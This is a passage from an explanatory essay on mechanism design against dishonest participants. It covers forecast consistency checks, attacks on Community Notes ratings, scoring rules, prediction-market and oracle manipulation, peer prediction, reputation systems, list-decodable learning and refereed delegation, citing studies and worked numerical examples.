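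Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall link between consistency and accuracy to better models being better at both. That explanation depends on the models trying to be accurate, and a liar isn't. Each of the ten checks is a rule that every proper probability distribution satisfies, even a false one. So a liar who picks a false distribution and answers every question from it will pass all ten.

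For example, suppose the chance of a drought is 20%, and grain prices have a 90% chance of rising if there is a drought and a 10% chance if there isn't. The liar draws reports from a different distribution.

| Forecast | True probability | Coherent liar |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| No drought | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Prices rise, given a drought | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Prices rise, given no drought | 0.10 | 0.80 |
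| Drought and price rise | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Prices rise | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Drought or price rise | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The liar's numbers are perfectly consistent. The first and third multiply to give the fifth (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14), and the chance of a price rise is 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.38, as it should be. Now suppose an honest but careless forecaster puts the chance of drought at 0.20 and, when asked separately, the chance of no drought at 0.70. This forecaster fails the test, so a system that trusted whoever was more consistent would choose the liar, even though both of the honest forecaster's numbers are far closer to the truth than the liar's.

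Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to fit together better. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also note that answering 50% to every question passes three of the ten checks.

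In a more recent experiment, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which had access to news searches. When they simply asked a language model to reconcile related forecasts, it removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. A small model that they trained on real outcomes removed 82 to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. This model read the forecaster's reasoning as well as the numbers, and without the reasoning the improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%. Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more reliably than enforcing consistency improves accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that forecasters trained on real outcomes became more consistent without being trained for consistency.

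Real outcomes expose a coherent liar. On questions like the one about drought, a forecaster who says 0.70 when the true chance is 0.20 will have an average Brier score of about 0.41, compared with 0.16 for one who says 0.20 and 0.25 for one who always says 0.50. A few dozen resolved questions would reveal the difference. Nobody can make that comparison yet for distant events. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028 so that people could evaluate forecasters without waiting, but a coherent liar would get a perfect score on these checks.

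### Community Notes

Several of these problems arise in Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Meta, TikTok and Google use similar systems. X has no verified answers to check the ratings against, and a simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide, so X looks for notes that people with different viewpoints agree are helpful.

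Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain how the algorithm infers those viewpoints. It scores the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the average rating, i(u) is how lenient the user is, i(n) is how helpful the note is, and f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the user and the note on a single scale. The algorithm chooses all these values together so that the formula matches the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for extreme values. Users who rate the same notes similarly end up close together on the scale. In practice, the scale usually corresponds to political orientation.

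For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a straight line to a graph with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical axis, where "helpful" is 1 and "not helpful" is 0. If raters at −0.5 all choose "helpful" and raters at 0.5 all choose "not helpful", the line falls from 1 to 0 and its height is 0.5 at viewpoint 0. If both groups choose "helpful", the line is flat at 1. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint. The note's helpfulness is the line's height at viewpoint 0, minus an allowance for lenient raters. X displays a note only if its helpfulness is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

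A user's viewpoint is thus a kind of track record, and an attacker can manufacture one. Selvam and colleagues describe an attack in which a group of accounts first rates ordinary notes as people of various political views would. Once the accounts appear to be spread across the scale, they all rate the same target note "helpful", and the algorithm counts their agreement as a consensus between opposing sides. In a simulation with X's published data, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes reached viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4.

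Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings would push a note over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of notes with below-median helpfulness if the attacker's accounts stayed within the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts had reached, and for 10.7% if they could also use more extreme viewpoints. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify ten accounts. None of the notes that users had clearly judged unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold at that cost.

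Rating a note "not helpful" is sometimes the best way to promote it. If all the note's supporters are at −0.5, a "not helpful" rating from an account at −1 tilts the line up to the right, which raises the line's height in the middle.

Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has adopted a defence that came out of the study. X recalculates each note's score using only ratings it asked for, and doesn't display the note if the result differs too much from the original score. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them about, so if X asked 1% of users about each note, they would need about 100 times as many accounts. X also looks for groups of accounts that often rate the same notes, which makes it risky to reuse accounts. The cost calculation left out these safeguards, so it applies to the central algorithm and doesn't show how hard it is to attack X today.

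Suppressing good notes may be easier than promoting bad ones. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 users. Some of these users were bad raters, who rated honestly except when a note was good enough to display. The algorithm filters out users if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match its final decisions. This filter caught most of the bad raters when there were few of them, but when they reached about 12% of users, it stopped working and the algorithm displayed none of the helpful notes.

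The filter failed because it grades users against decisions that their own ratings helped produce, without an independent standard. Once the bad raters could keep good notes from being displayed, their ratings matched the outcome and they looked reliable. This is the mirror-image problem again, but it appears even when bad raters are far fewer than half of all raters, because a note needs broad support to be displayed and a minority can withhold it.

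In simulations by Truong and colleagues, bad raters who targeted only notes from one side of the political scale had to make up about 20% of users to suppress all of those notes. Notes from the other side were unaffected. When the honest users were polarized or preferred to rate notes from one side, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes with as little as 5% of users. Even with no bad raters, the algorithm failed to display 30 to 40% of the helpful notes.

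*Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings, and warned that they disproportionately influence the scale of viewpoints itself. In simulations for *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), removing a tiny number of very active raters changed which notes the algorithm selected. The most active raters were also the most prone to political bias. X checks for the influence of very active raters by recalculating scores without the most active 0.1%.

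The active raters need not be liars. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined notes that X displayed and later withdrew, and found that ratings from people whose viewpoints differed from those of a note's supporters contributed most to its withdrawal. These ratings may be the cross-party scrutiny that the system was designed to obtain, or they may come from a coordinated campaign against notes that one side dislikes, and the record would look much the same in either case.

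## Paying participants to report honestly

The Barclays submitters who skewed their Libor figures were helping colleagues make money, and a large enough reward for accuracy might have changed what they did. Payment can also make sabotage expensive for someone who wants the answer to be wrong, but a saboteur who values the damage more than the money will give up the money. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) distinguishes "strategic" crowdsourcing workers, who submit whatever earns them most, from "adversarial" workers, who may collude to disrupt the system and are unlikely to respond to pay.

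### Scoring rules for forecasts

If the true answer eventually comes out, the aggregator can pay for accuracy. A *scoring rule* sets the payment based on the probability a forecaster reported and the actual outcome. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) defines a rule as *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe. A rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected payment.

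Some payment rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and she is paid $10 times the probability she gave to what happened. Reporting 0.70 earns her $5.80 on average, but reporting certain rain earns $7.00, so she exaggerates. The log rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is strictly proper. The table shows her payments under this rule if she gets $10 plus $10 times the natural logarithm.

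| Reported chance of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $8.95 | −$13.03 | $2.35 |
| 0.70 (her belief) | $6.43 | −$2.04 | $3.89 |
| 0.60 | $4.89 | $0.84 | $3.68 |
| 0.30 (inverted) | −$2.04 | $6.43 | $0.50 |

The last column shows how much each lie costs her on average. Inverting the forecast costs $3.39, but shading it to 0.60 costs only about 20 cents. Someone who believes p and reports q loses an average of p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), multiplied here by $10. For small lies, this loss grows roughly with the square of the distance between p and q, so halving the distance cuts the loss to about a quarter. A forecaster with something to gain elsewhere will therefore usually shade a little. Larger payments make lying more expensive, but they would have to be enormous to outweigh an interest like Deutsche Bank's in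 Libor.

### What a manipulator loses in a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 55 cents then implies a probability of about 55%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can expect to profit by trading against it, while a trader who wants to mislead people who rely on the price has to buy at prices that are too high or sell at prices that are too low.

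The cost is easy to calculate on Manifold, where traders deal with an automated market maker. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes its basic pricing rule. The market maker holds "yes" and "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total number of shares it holds. With 1,000 of each, the price is 0.50. When someone buys "yes", the market maker turns their money into equal numbers of both shares, then gives them "yes" shares until the product of its two holdings is the same as before.

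A manipulator who wants to raise the price to 0.55 has to pay 105.5 units for 201 "yes" shares. If the true probability is 0.50, those shares are worth 100.5 units, so the manipulator expects to lose five units. A trader who knows the true probability can expect to gain the same five units by buying "no" shares until the price returns to 0.50.

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can make a market more accurate. In their model, a manipulator's orders raise the returns to informed trading, according to the summary in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). The manipulator in effect subsidizes anyone who finds out the truth. If traders expect manipulators, more of them will do the research, and their trades will correct the price and may add information that it lacked.

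The argument depends on traders having better information than the price reflects. But a large order could also come from someone who knows something they don't, and *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) notes that this possibility is why large orders move prices in the standard models. Traders who treat a false price as evidence will leave part of the error uncorrected.

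### Field experiments on false prices

Early experiments suggested that betting markets recover quickly from manipulation. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds was gone within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election and found that prices soon recovered.

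Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They made one bet in each market of the first group to raise the price by five percentage points, one in each market of the second to lower it by five, and none in the third. The bets opened a ten-point gap between the average prices of the first two groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

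In their model, each trader's belief is a mixture of a private estimate and the current price. The more weight traders give the price, the longer a false price lasts, and if they rely on it entirely, the price never recovers. This may explain why the correction stalled. The experimental results were consistent with this explanation. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had an estimate for the same question, prices recovered 47% of the way in a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, although the difference was only marginally significant. Markets with more traders also recovered faster.

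The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. In a market priced near 50%, someone who corrected the price could expect to earn at most ten cents. The experiment shows that false prices can last when there is little profit in correcting them, so it is only a weak test of Hanson and Oprea's argument.

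In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Prices seemed to recover faster, but a gap remained on every day they measured. Rasooly and Rozzi expect manipulation to last longer in very large markets, because undoing it takes more money and a large bet looks better informed, but nobody has tested this. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate markets comes from markets that capped each trader's position, so no single trader could move the price much.

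### Changing the outcome

Paying for accuracy also fails if participants can change the outcome that determines the payment. Dai and colleagues found this on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction-market platforms. In February 2026, Polymarket introduced a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who holds these contracts can buy Bitcoin on an ordinary exchange in the last few seconds, which pushes up the price that settles the bet.

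After the launch, net buying or selling on the largest exchange, Binance, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window, and part of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds. Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual final trading as manipulated. Sides that the market gave at least a 90% chance lost 34% of the time when a late push went against them, compared with 1% in normal windows.

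The researchers traced $8.2 million of profit in the manipulated windows to 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract, and found that ordinary retail traders bore most of the losses. They identified the 821 accounts by their profits, so they can't be sure of any one trader's intent.

Hanson and Oprea's informed traders could not have stopped this by knowing more about Bitcoin's value, because the contract paid on the recorded price. Polymarket stopped it in August 2026 by settling on the average price over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, the same method identified 921 accounts, which made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. Those accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

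### Paying for agreement

Many questions never get an official answer, or get one too late to use for payment. *Peer prediction* instead pays participants by comparing their reports with one another. It pays for agreement beyond what chance would produce, because participants paid for any agreement could all give the same answer every time without looking at the question.

Suppose two workers, A and B, label pictures as "bus" or "no bus". Buses appear in 30% of the pictures, and each worker is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. If both report honestly, 100 pictures will typically give these results.

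| | B says "bus" | B says "no bus" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "bus" | 25 | 9 |
| A says "no bus" | 9 | 57 |

Workers A and B agree on 82 of 100 pictures. Each says "bus" 34% of the time, so if their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.34² + 0.66², or 55%, of the pictures. A simple rule pays each worker one cent for every percentage point by which their actual agreement exceeds this chance rate, which comes to 27 cents per picture. If A stops looking and always says "no bus", A and B agree 66% of the time, which is also the rate expected by chance, so A earns nothing.

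Suppose both workers swap the labels, saying "bus" when they see no bus and "no bus" when they see one. The 25 and the 57 change places, but the workers still agree on 82 pictures, would still be expected to agree on 55 by chance, and still get 27 cents each. If only one of them swaps, they agree on 18 pictures, compared with 45 expected by chance, and each must pay 27 cents.

| | B is honest | B swaps |
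|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 27 cents each | −27 cents each |
| A swaps | −27 cents each | 27 cents each |

Each worker does best by doing what the other does, so honesty by both is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither gains by changing alone. Lying by both is also an equilibrium. The same holds for a crowd of any size.

Schoenebeck and colleagues use a different formula. For each of the table's four cells, it takes the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, between the actual share of pictures and the share expected by chance. The payment is half the sum of these differences. In the bus example, each difference is 0.134, so the payment is again 0.27. Because the formula ignores signs, even a worker who is the only one to swap answers gets the full 0.27. The payment depends on how much information the reports contain, and an inverting liar's reports contain as much as an honest worker's.

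As with track records, the aggregator needs an anchor or some other outside knowledge to know whether to take the reports at face value or reverse them. For example, if it knows that roughly 30% of the pictures contain buses, it can infer that a crowd answering "bus" 66% of the time is reversing its answers.

Honesty has a practical advantage over swapping because it doesn't require workers to coordinate. But colluders can coordinate, and if they would profit from a wrong answer, the payment rule gives them no reason to prefer the truth.

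### Crowds with some hostile members

Schoenebeck and colleagues also asked whether peer prediction can keep self-interested workers honest when a fraction β of the crowd is hostile. The hostile workers see their own signals, collude and report anything they like. The researchers wanted honesty to be an equilibrium for everyone else, to pay at least as much as any other arrangement, and to pay strictly more than answering without looking at the task. The first two conditions hold to within a small error, and swapping labels may still pay as much as honesty.

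The simplest version pays each worker by comparing their reports with those of one randomly chosen peer, who may be hostile. With many tasks, the error is about 4β, where β is the fraction of workers who are hostile. In the bus example, where an honest worker earns 0.27, having 5% hostile workers could let others gain up to 0.20 by lying. Above about 6.7%, the guarantee no longer holds.

A more elaborate version compares each worker with every other worker on a separate batch of tasks, then uses an algorithm that can recover the honest pattern even if some whole batches are false. The error shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, but the proof requires β to be below 1/900, so a crowd of 1,000 can contain at most one hostile worker. A variant for questions with a true answer, which the mechanism estimates, requires β to be a third of that limit or less.

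These limits are far below majority voting's limit of one-half, but they come from the proof for one learning algorithm and don't show that the payments fail at 1%. A better algorithm would raise the limits. The guarantee covers only the incentives of the self-interested workers. Schoenebeck and colleagues left detecting and punishing hostile workers to later research.

The "hybrid crowd" in the paper by Han and colleagues is a mixture of experts and non-experts, although Guo and Kong cite the paper as another treatment of crowds with hostile members. The experts have finely graded evidence about, say, the chance of rain, while non-experts can tell only whether rain is likely. Han and colleagues designed payments that give both groups a reason to report what they know in the form they know it. All the participants in their model respond to payment, so the paper gives no limit on how many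 hostile participants the method can tolerate.

### Settling bets by a vote

Polymarket pays for agreement with large sums at stake. When traders dispute the result of a bet, it usually relies on UMA, an *oracle* (a service that reports outcomes to a market). In the process that *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, between two hours and two days. About 1.5% of proposals are challenged, and disputes can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens. Voters submit hidden votes and reveal them later, and those who vote "incorrectly" lose some of their tokens.

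In practice, voting "incorrectly" means voting with the minority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, points out that this rewards voters for matching the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The system often works because the truth is the most obvious answer to coordinate on. But a voter who cares only about the reward should vote "yes" if she thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will, even if she is sure the answer is "no".

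Votes count in proportion to tokens, so false identities add no voting power, and a large holder doesn't need them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, explain how such a holder can profit. Once the true result of a bet is clear, contracts on the losing side may cost almost nothing. At two cents each, a million of them cost $20,000. If the holder then wins the vote for the false answer, the contracts pay out $1 million. The penalty for voting with the minority falls on those who told the truth. All the votes are valid, and the procedure defines the winning answer as correct, so it has no grounds for reversing the result.

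UMA's designers intended corruption to cost more than it could earn, because an attacker would have to buy many tokens and a successful attack should lower the value of the attacker's own tokens. Liu and colleagues object that the loss in token value has no fixed relation to the gain from any particular bet and doesn't compensate the traders who were cheated. An attacker who already owns enough tokens also doesn't have to buy them. *SoK* found that five accounts held 45.6% of the votes and that 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass a decision.

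In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. According to Liu and colleagues, someone proposed "yes" when no qualifying agreement existed, and a vote upheld that answer after it was challenged. *Accord* (2026) attributes the result to one actor with about 25% of the voting power, which would not normally be enough to win alone. *SoK* uses this market to illustrate how a large holder who visibly backs a false answer may make other voters afraid to vote for the truth.

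### An 87% vote on a ceasefire

A dispute in spring 2026 was harder to judge. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a contract on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel had agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. Garrick Wilhelm, who had bet $567 against a ceasefire, read the rules and disagreed. Voters cast 87% of the tokens for the view that the truce covered Hezbollah, and Wilhelm lost his money.

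Wilhelm told token holders that the decision was wrong, and he joined other losing traders in a forum about alleged manipulation by large holders. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on a few traders who had lost bets. The founder of UMA.rocks, which votes on behalf of holders who pool their tokens, said many traders don't read the rules properly. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote and that the system avoids giving the decision to any single party.

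The size of the majority doesn't show whether voters were honest, because those who expected the broader reading to win, or had bet on it, would have voted the same way as those who sincerely accepted it. The Journal found that, over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the outcome in nearly one dispute in five, and that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputes. These figures show that many voters had a motive to lie, but not how they voted on the ceasefire. One voter who regularly bet on the disputes he judged said this made the decisions better, because people without a stake spent "five minutes max" on research.

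Polymarket has since built new software that can take results from UMA, Chainlink (a data service) and other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gave 2 November as the tentative date for using it in new markets. More sources would help where a reliable data feed exists, but a price feed can't be used to settle whether a truce with Lebanon includes Hezbollah.

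Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but adding a trusted review. Before a vote, the system would estimate how much someone could earn from a false result, and go ahead only if controlling the vote meant risking at least that much. Anyone who thought the result was wrong could post a bond and ask for a review. If the reviewers agreed, the voters responsible would lose their stakes, which would compensate the traders they had harmed. The system would also pay voters for checking evidence. In simulations using past Polymarket disputes, 99% of the markets that met the security requirement needed rewards of no more than about $120 under the main cost assumptions.

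This removes the profit from lying, as long as the reviewers are honest and somebody asks for a review. A voter who wants the false result for its own sake could still try to get it, at the cost of the stake.

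## Getting the truth when liars are the majority

Most of the defences so far need honest participants to outnumber the liars, or need liars who want money more than they want the false answer. Suppose neither condition holds, and only 30 of 100 participants are honest. A procedure that treats everyone alike receives several contradictory sets of reports. If it accepts the largest group's reports, it will choose the liars' answer. Accepting the smallest group's reports would be no better, because some of the liars could arrange to form that group.

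The 70 liars can also split up, with two groups of 30 each supporting a different false answer. Each group is then as large and as coherent as the honest one, so the mirror-image problem recurs with two false answers instead of one. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* describes the same attack on a rating system, in which the liars copy the honest raters' pattern of scores exactly but shuffle which items get which scores.

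The share of liars is also seldom fixed, because in many online systems one person can open any number of false accounts, known as *Sybils*. Attacking Community Notes costs about $3 per account. At that price, someone could outnumber 1,000 honest users for about $3,000, or make up 90% of all users for $27,000. A procedure that tolerates 40% liars then protects only against attackers with small budgets. Weighting votes by tokens, as in Polymarket's disputes, only shifts the advantage to large token holders.

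To do better, honest participants need something that liars can't copy, such as their own experience of the results or a way to check a claim.

### Favours between strangers

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, studied a community of n users in which most may be dishonest. In his main example, two users meet at random in each round, and one of them, Alice, can do a favour for the other, Bob. She loses 1 and he gains 1 + ε on average, so everyone gains if everyone does favours. But Bob's gain from a given favour is either 0 or a larger amount, ρ, so when he reports that he got nothing, other users can't tell whether the favour failed by chance, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

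Christiano's benchmark is the total payoff the honest users would have earned if they had known one another from the start, always dealt with one another and never with anyone else. Their *regret* is how far their actual total payoff falls short of this benchmark. In the favours game, if a fraction β of users are dishonest and there have been k rounds for every user, the benchmark is (1 − β)εk for each honest user.

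The protocol's guarantee covers every possible group of users who follow it, all at the same time, so it doesn't depend on identifying which group is honest. Liars can form their own group and do one another favours. An honest user who deals with them gets little back, and she knows what she received even if she can't prove it to anyone. Liars can copy the honest users' reports, but they keep her trust only if they also treat her well, in which case they do her no harm.

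A central program keeps a table with a trust value P for each pair of users, which is the probability that it lets them deal with each other when they meet. All the values start at 1. After each round, the users report their payoffs, and a learning algorithm chooses two adjustments for each pair, a *cut* C and a *join* J. The new value is

P − C × P + J × (1 − P).

At P = 0.8, a cut of 0.25 on its own lowers the value to 0.6, and a join of 0.25 raises it to 0.85. The join never quite reaches zero, so even a pair with a very poor history occasionally gets another chance.

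This protects every group H because the learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed policy for joining and cutting pairs. One such policy joins every pair inside H and cuts every pair with only one member in H. If H's members were earning much less than their benchmark, this policy would have done considerably better than the algorithm, so they must be earning close to it. The argument works only if trust changes slowly, and this requirement makes the final bound weaker than it might otherwise be.

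The protocol also has to keep track of favours, because one side loses and the other gains. It gives each user a balance in a digital currency and moves currency from Bob to Alice after a favour. In the simpler schemes that Christiano tried first, manipulators could hoard the currency until honest users had none left to trade with. His solution measures changes in the logarithm of a balance, so a unit of currency counts for more as a user runs low. No balance reaches zero, so the protocol never has to block honest users for lack of funds.

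### The price of a dishonest majority

After T rounds, the honest users' total payoff falls short of the benchmark by at most a constant times

ρ(nT²)^(1/3).

If every user has k rounds, the shortfall comes to ρk^(2/3) per user, or ρk^(2/3)/(1 − β) per honest user. The benchmark grows in proportion to k and the shortfall grows more slowly, so the honest users eventually do almost as well as if they had excluded the liars from the start. The result depends on the share of the community that is honest, not on the community's size.

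The guarantee can take a very long time to apply, though. Suppose a favour costs 1 and has an even chance of being worth 4 or nothing, so ε is 1 and ρ is 4. The middle column of the table shows how many rounds per user it takes before the theorem guarantees honest users any gain, leaving out the constant factor.

| Dishonest users | Christiano's bound | If regret fell to the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
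| 50% | 4,096 | 256 |
| 90% | 64 million | 160,000 |
| 99% | 64 trillion | 1.6 billion |

The last column uses a lower bound that Christiano also proved. No protocol can guarantee regret below the order of ρ√(nT), because honest users need that much experience to tell dishonest users from unlucky ones. He thought a better protocol could probably reach this limit. The figures are so high partly because users meet at random. When 99% of users are dishonest, an honest user meets another honest one only once in 100 meetings.

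Christiano lists several other limits. The protocol relies on a central program that solves a large optimization problem. It handles one interaction at a time, so it can help a user decide whether to deal with a particular merchant but not which of 100 merchants is best. It also assumes that honest users follow the rules, although each could gain in the short run by understating her payoffs.

It also doesn't solve the problem of false identities. Each dishonest user can still do some damage, up to the bound, so an attacker with 10,000 accounts can do more harm than one with ten. Christiano suggests that new users pay a deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction goes well, so an attacker would have to be useful to recover the deposits.

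### Sharing advice with unreliable strangers

Two years later, *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) dealt with choosing among many options. Each user repeatedly picks one of M experts to follow, then sees how well every expert would have done and posts those results on a public board. Dishonest users can post anything. Honest users want to learn from one another's results but don't know whose posts are genuine.

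In this algorithm, each expert has its own small learning program that decides which users to advise. For each user, the program checks whether the expert's advice has worked better than the advice the user would otherwise have followed. Liars can report excellent results for a bad expert, but these reports mainly lead the program to offer that expert's advice to the liars. If an honest user follows the advice, her own losses soon stop the program from offering it to her.

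A user who learns alone has a regret of about √(k log M) after k decisions. If fewer than half of the users are honest and there are h of them, the algorithm reduces this to about

√(k[(log M)/h + log(1/(1 − β))]).

The first term covers finding the best expert, work that the honest users share. The second covers finding out which group a user belongs to, which each user must do herself. With a million experts and 1,000 honest users among 100,000, the bound is about 58% of the bound for someone learning alone, again leaving out constant factors, so even a crowd that is 99% dishonest is worth consulting. If 90% of a 1,000-member crowd were honest, a similar formula would give about 13%.

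This result is much better for small honest minorities than the one for favours, but the users also get better information. They see how every expert would have done, including those they didn't follow, whereas users in the favours game see only the results of meetings that went ahead.

Both results depend on decision-makers finding out how their decisions turned out. A radio device that transmits on a supposedly idle channel can detect interference if the channel was busy. A trader who wants to know whether a truce with Lebanon included Hezbollah gets no such feedback, because the only outcome she sees is the vote.

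### A short list instead of one answer

Without feedback, the aggregator can still narrow the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a data set in which only a known fraction of the points, 1 − β, are genuine. The rest may be anything, including points an adversary chose after seeing the genuine ones. The aggregator returns several candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. This is called *list-decodable learning*, after codes in which the receiver accepts a short list of possible messages.

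Suppose 100 thermometers report the temperature of a room, and only 20 are honest. The honest readings cluster around 20 degrees. False reports close to 20 degrees can't shift the estimate far, and those further away form other clusters, which the aggregator can list separately. To pass for the honest group, a false cluster needs about 20 thermometers, so the 80 liars can create at most four. The aggregator therefore lists at most five temperatures, one of which is about right.

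In general the list needs about 1/(1 − β) entries, or 100 if 99% of the data are false. It can't be much shorter, because liars can fill that many clusters with equally convincing data. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that the best entry is within a constant times

σ√(log(2/(1 − β))/(1 − β))

of the true one, where σ measures how widely the genuine points spread in any one direction. The factor multiplying σ is about 3.4 when 80% of the data are false and 23 when 99% are.

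These errors are large for a single temperature, but the bound is the same however many quantities each point records. If each genuine point consists of 10,000 independent measurements, it typically lies 100σ from the true average, because the small errors add up. With 80% false data, the best candidate on the list is much closer than that, provided the constant in the bound is modest. But the method needs at least as many genuine points as there are quantities to estimate.

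### A few trusted judgements

A list of five temperatures is useful to someone who can check it against her own thermometer. Charikar and colleagues point out that choosing among m candidates should take only about log m trusted data points, so a small amount of reliable data can make a large, mostly false dataset useful.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and 200 of them are honest and always right. The 800 liars form four groups of 200, and each group gives its own set of answers, half of them false. The aggregator now has five candidate sets. It picks questions at random, finds out the true answers for itself, and rejects any candidate that gets one wrong. Each false set survives a check with probability 1/2, so after nine checks the chance that any of the four survives is below 1%. With 99 false groups instead of four, 14 checks would be enough.

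Liars are harder to catch when they lie less. If each of the four groups gives false answers to only 5% of the questions, the aggregator needs 117 checks to be equally sure, but a false set that passes them would also do a tenth of the damage.

Real raters make mistakes and answer only some of the questions, so two of them may have no items in common. The method in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* fills in the missing ratings by assuming that reliable raters mostly agree about which items are best, which makes them a single large cluster. The manager of the project then rates some randomly chosen items and keeps the raters who fit those ratings best. She does this after everyone else has finished, so liars can't know which items to be honest about.

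In the paper's formulas, neither the manager's workload nor each rater's depends on the size of the crowd, but each rater's is much larger. Suppose one rater in four is reliable, and the manager wants to find a quarter of the items whose average quality is within 0.2 of the true best quarter's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constant factors, the formulas give about 440 ratings for the manager and 160,000 for each rater. If only one rater in eight is reliable, the manager needs about 510, while each rater needs 1.3 million. Those numbers are impractical for raters, though the paper describes its bound for them as probably not the best possible. The manager's share of the work is close to the minimum possible. A manager can therefore contribute relatively few trusted ratings even when most raters are hostile, but nobody has shown that the raters' share can be made practical at this level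 of generality.

### One honest party is enough

Some claims come with a method of checking them. In that case, the number of people who make a claim needn't matter at all.

In *refereed delegation*, a client with a weak computer asks several powerful ones, called servers, to do a long calculation. *Specular* (2022), a design for blockchains, describes the version with two servers, at least one of which is honest. If they return the same result, the client accepts it. If they disagree, the client looks for the point where their calculations part ways:

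1. It asks both servers for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. They send short fingerprints of it, which they can't change later.
2. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement is in the second half. If they differ, it is in the first half.
3. The client halves the remaining stretch in the same way until it contains a single step. The servers agree on the state before the step and disagree on the state after it.
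4. The client carries out that step itself and accepts the result of the server that got it right.

A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 halvings. The client does almost no work, and the dishonest server can't avoid being caught, because a false result must differ from the true calculation at some step.

The same idea works with many servers. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) puts everyone who commits to the same calculation on one team and has the teams play a knockout tournament. An honest participant has to win about 10 matches against 1,000 or so false versions, and about 20 against a million. An attacker gains nothing by adding accounts in support of an existing false version, because the new accounts join that version's team. The referee doesn't count supporters, so one honest participant can defeat any number of liars if she has time to play her matches.

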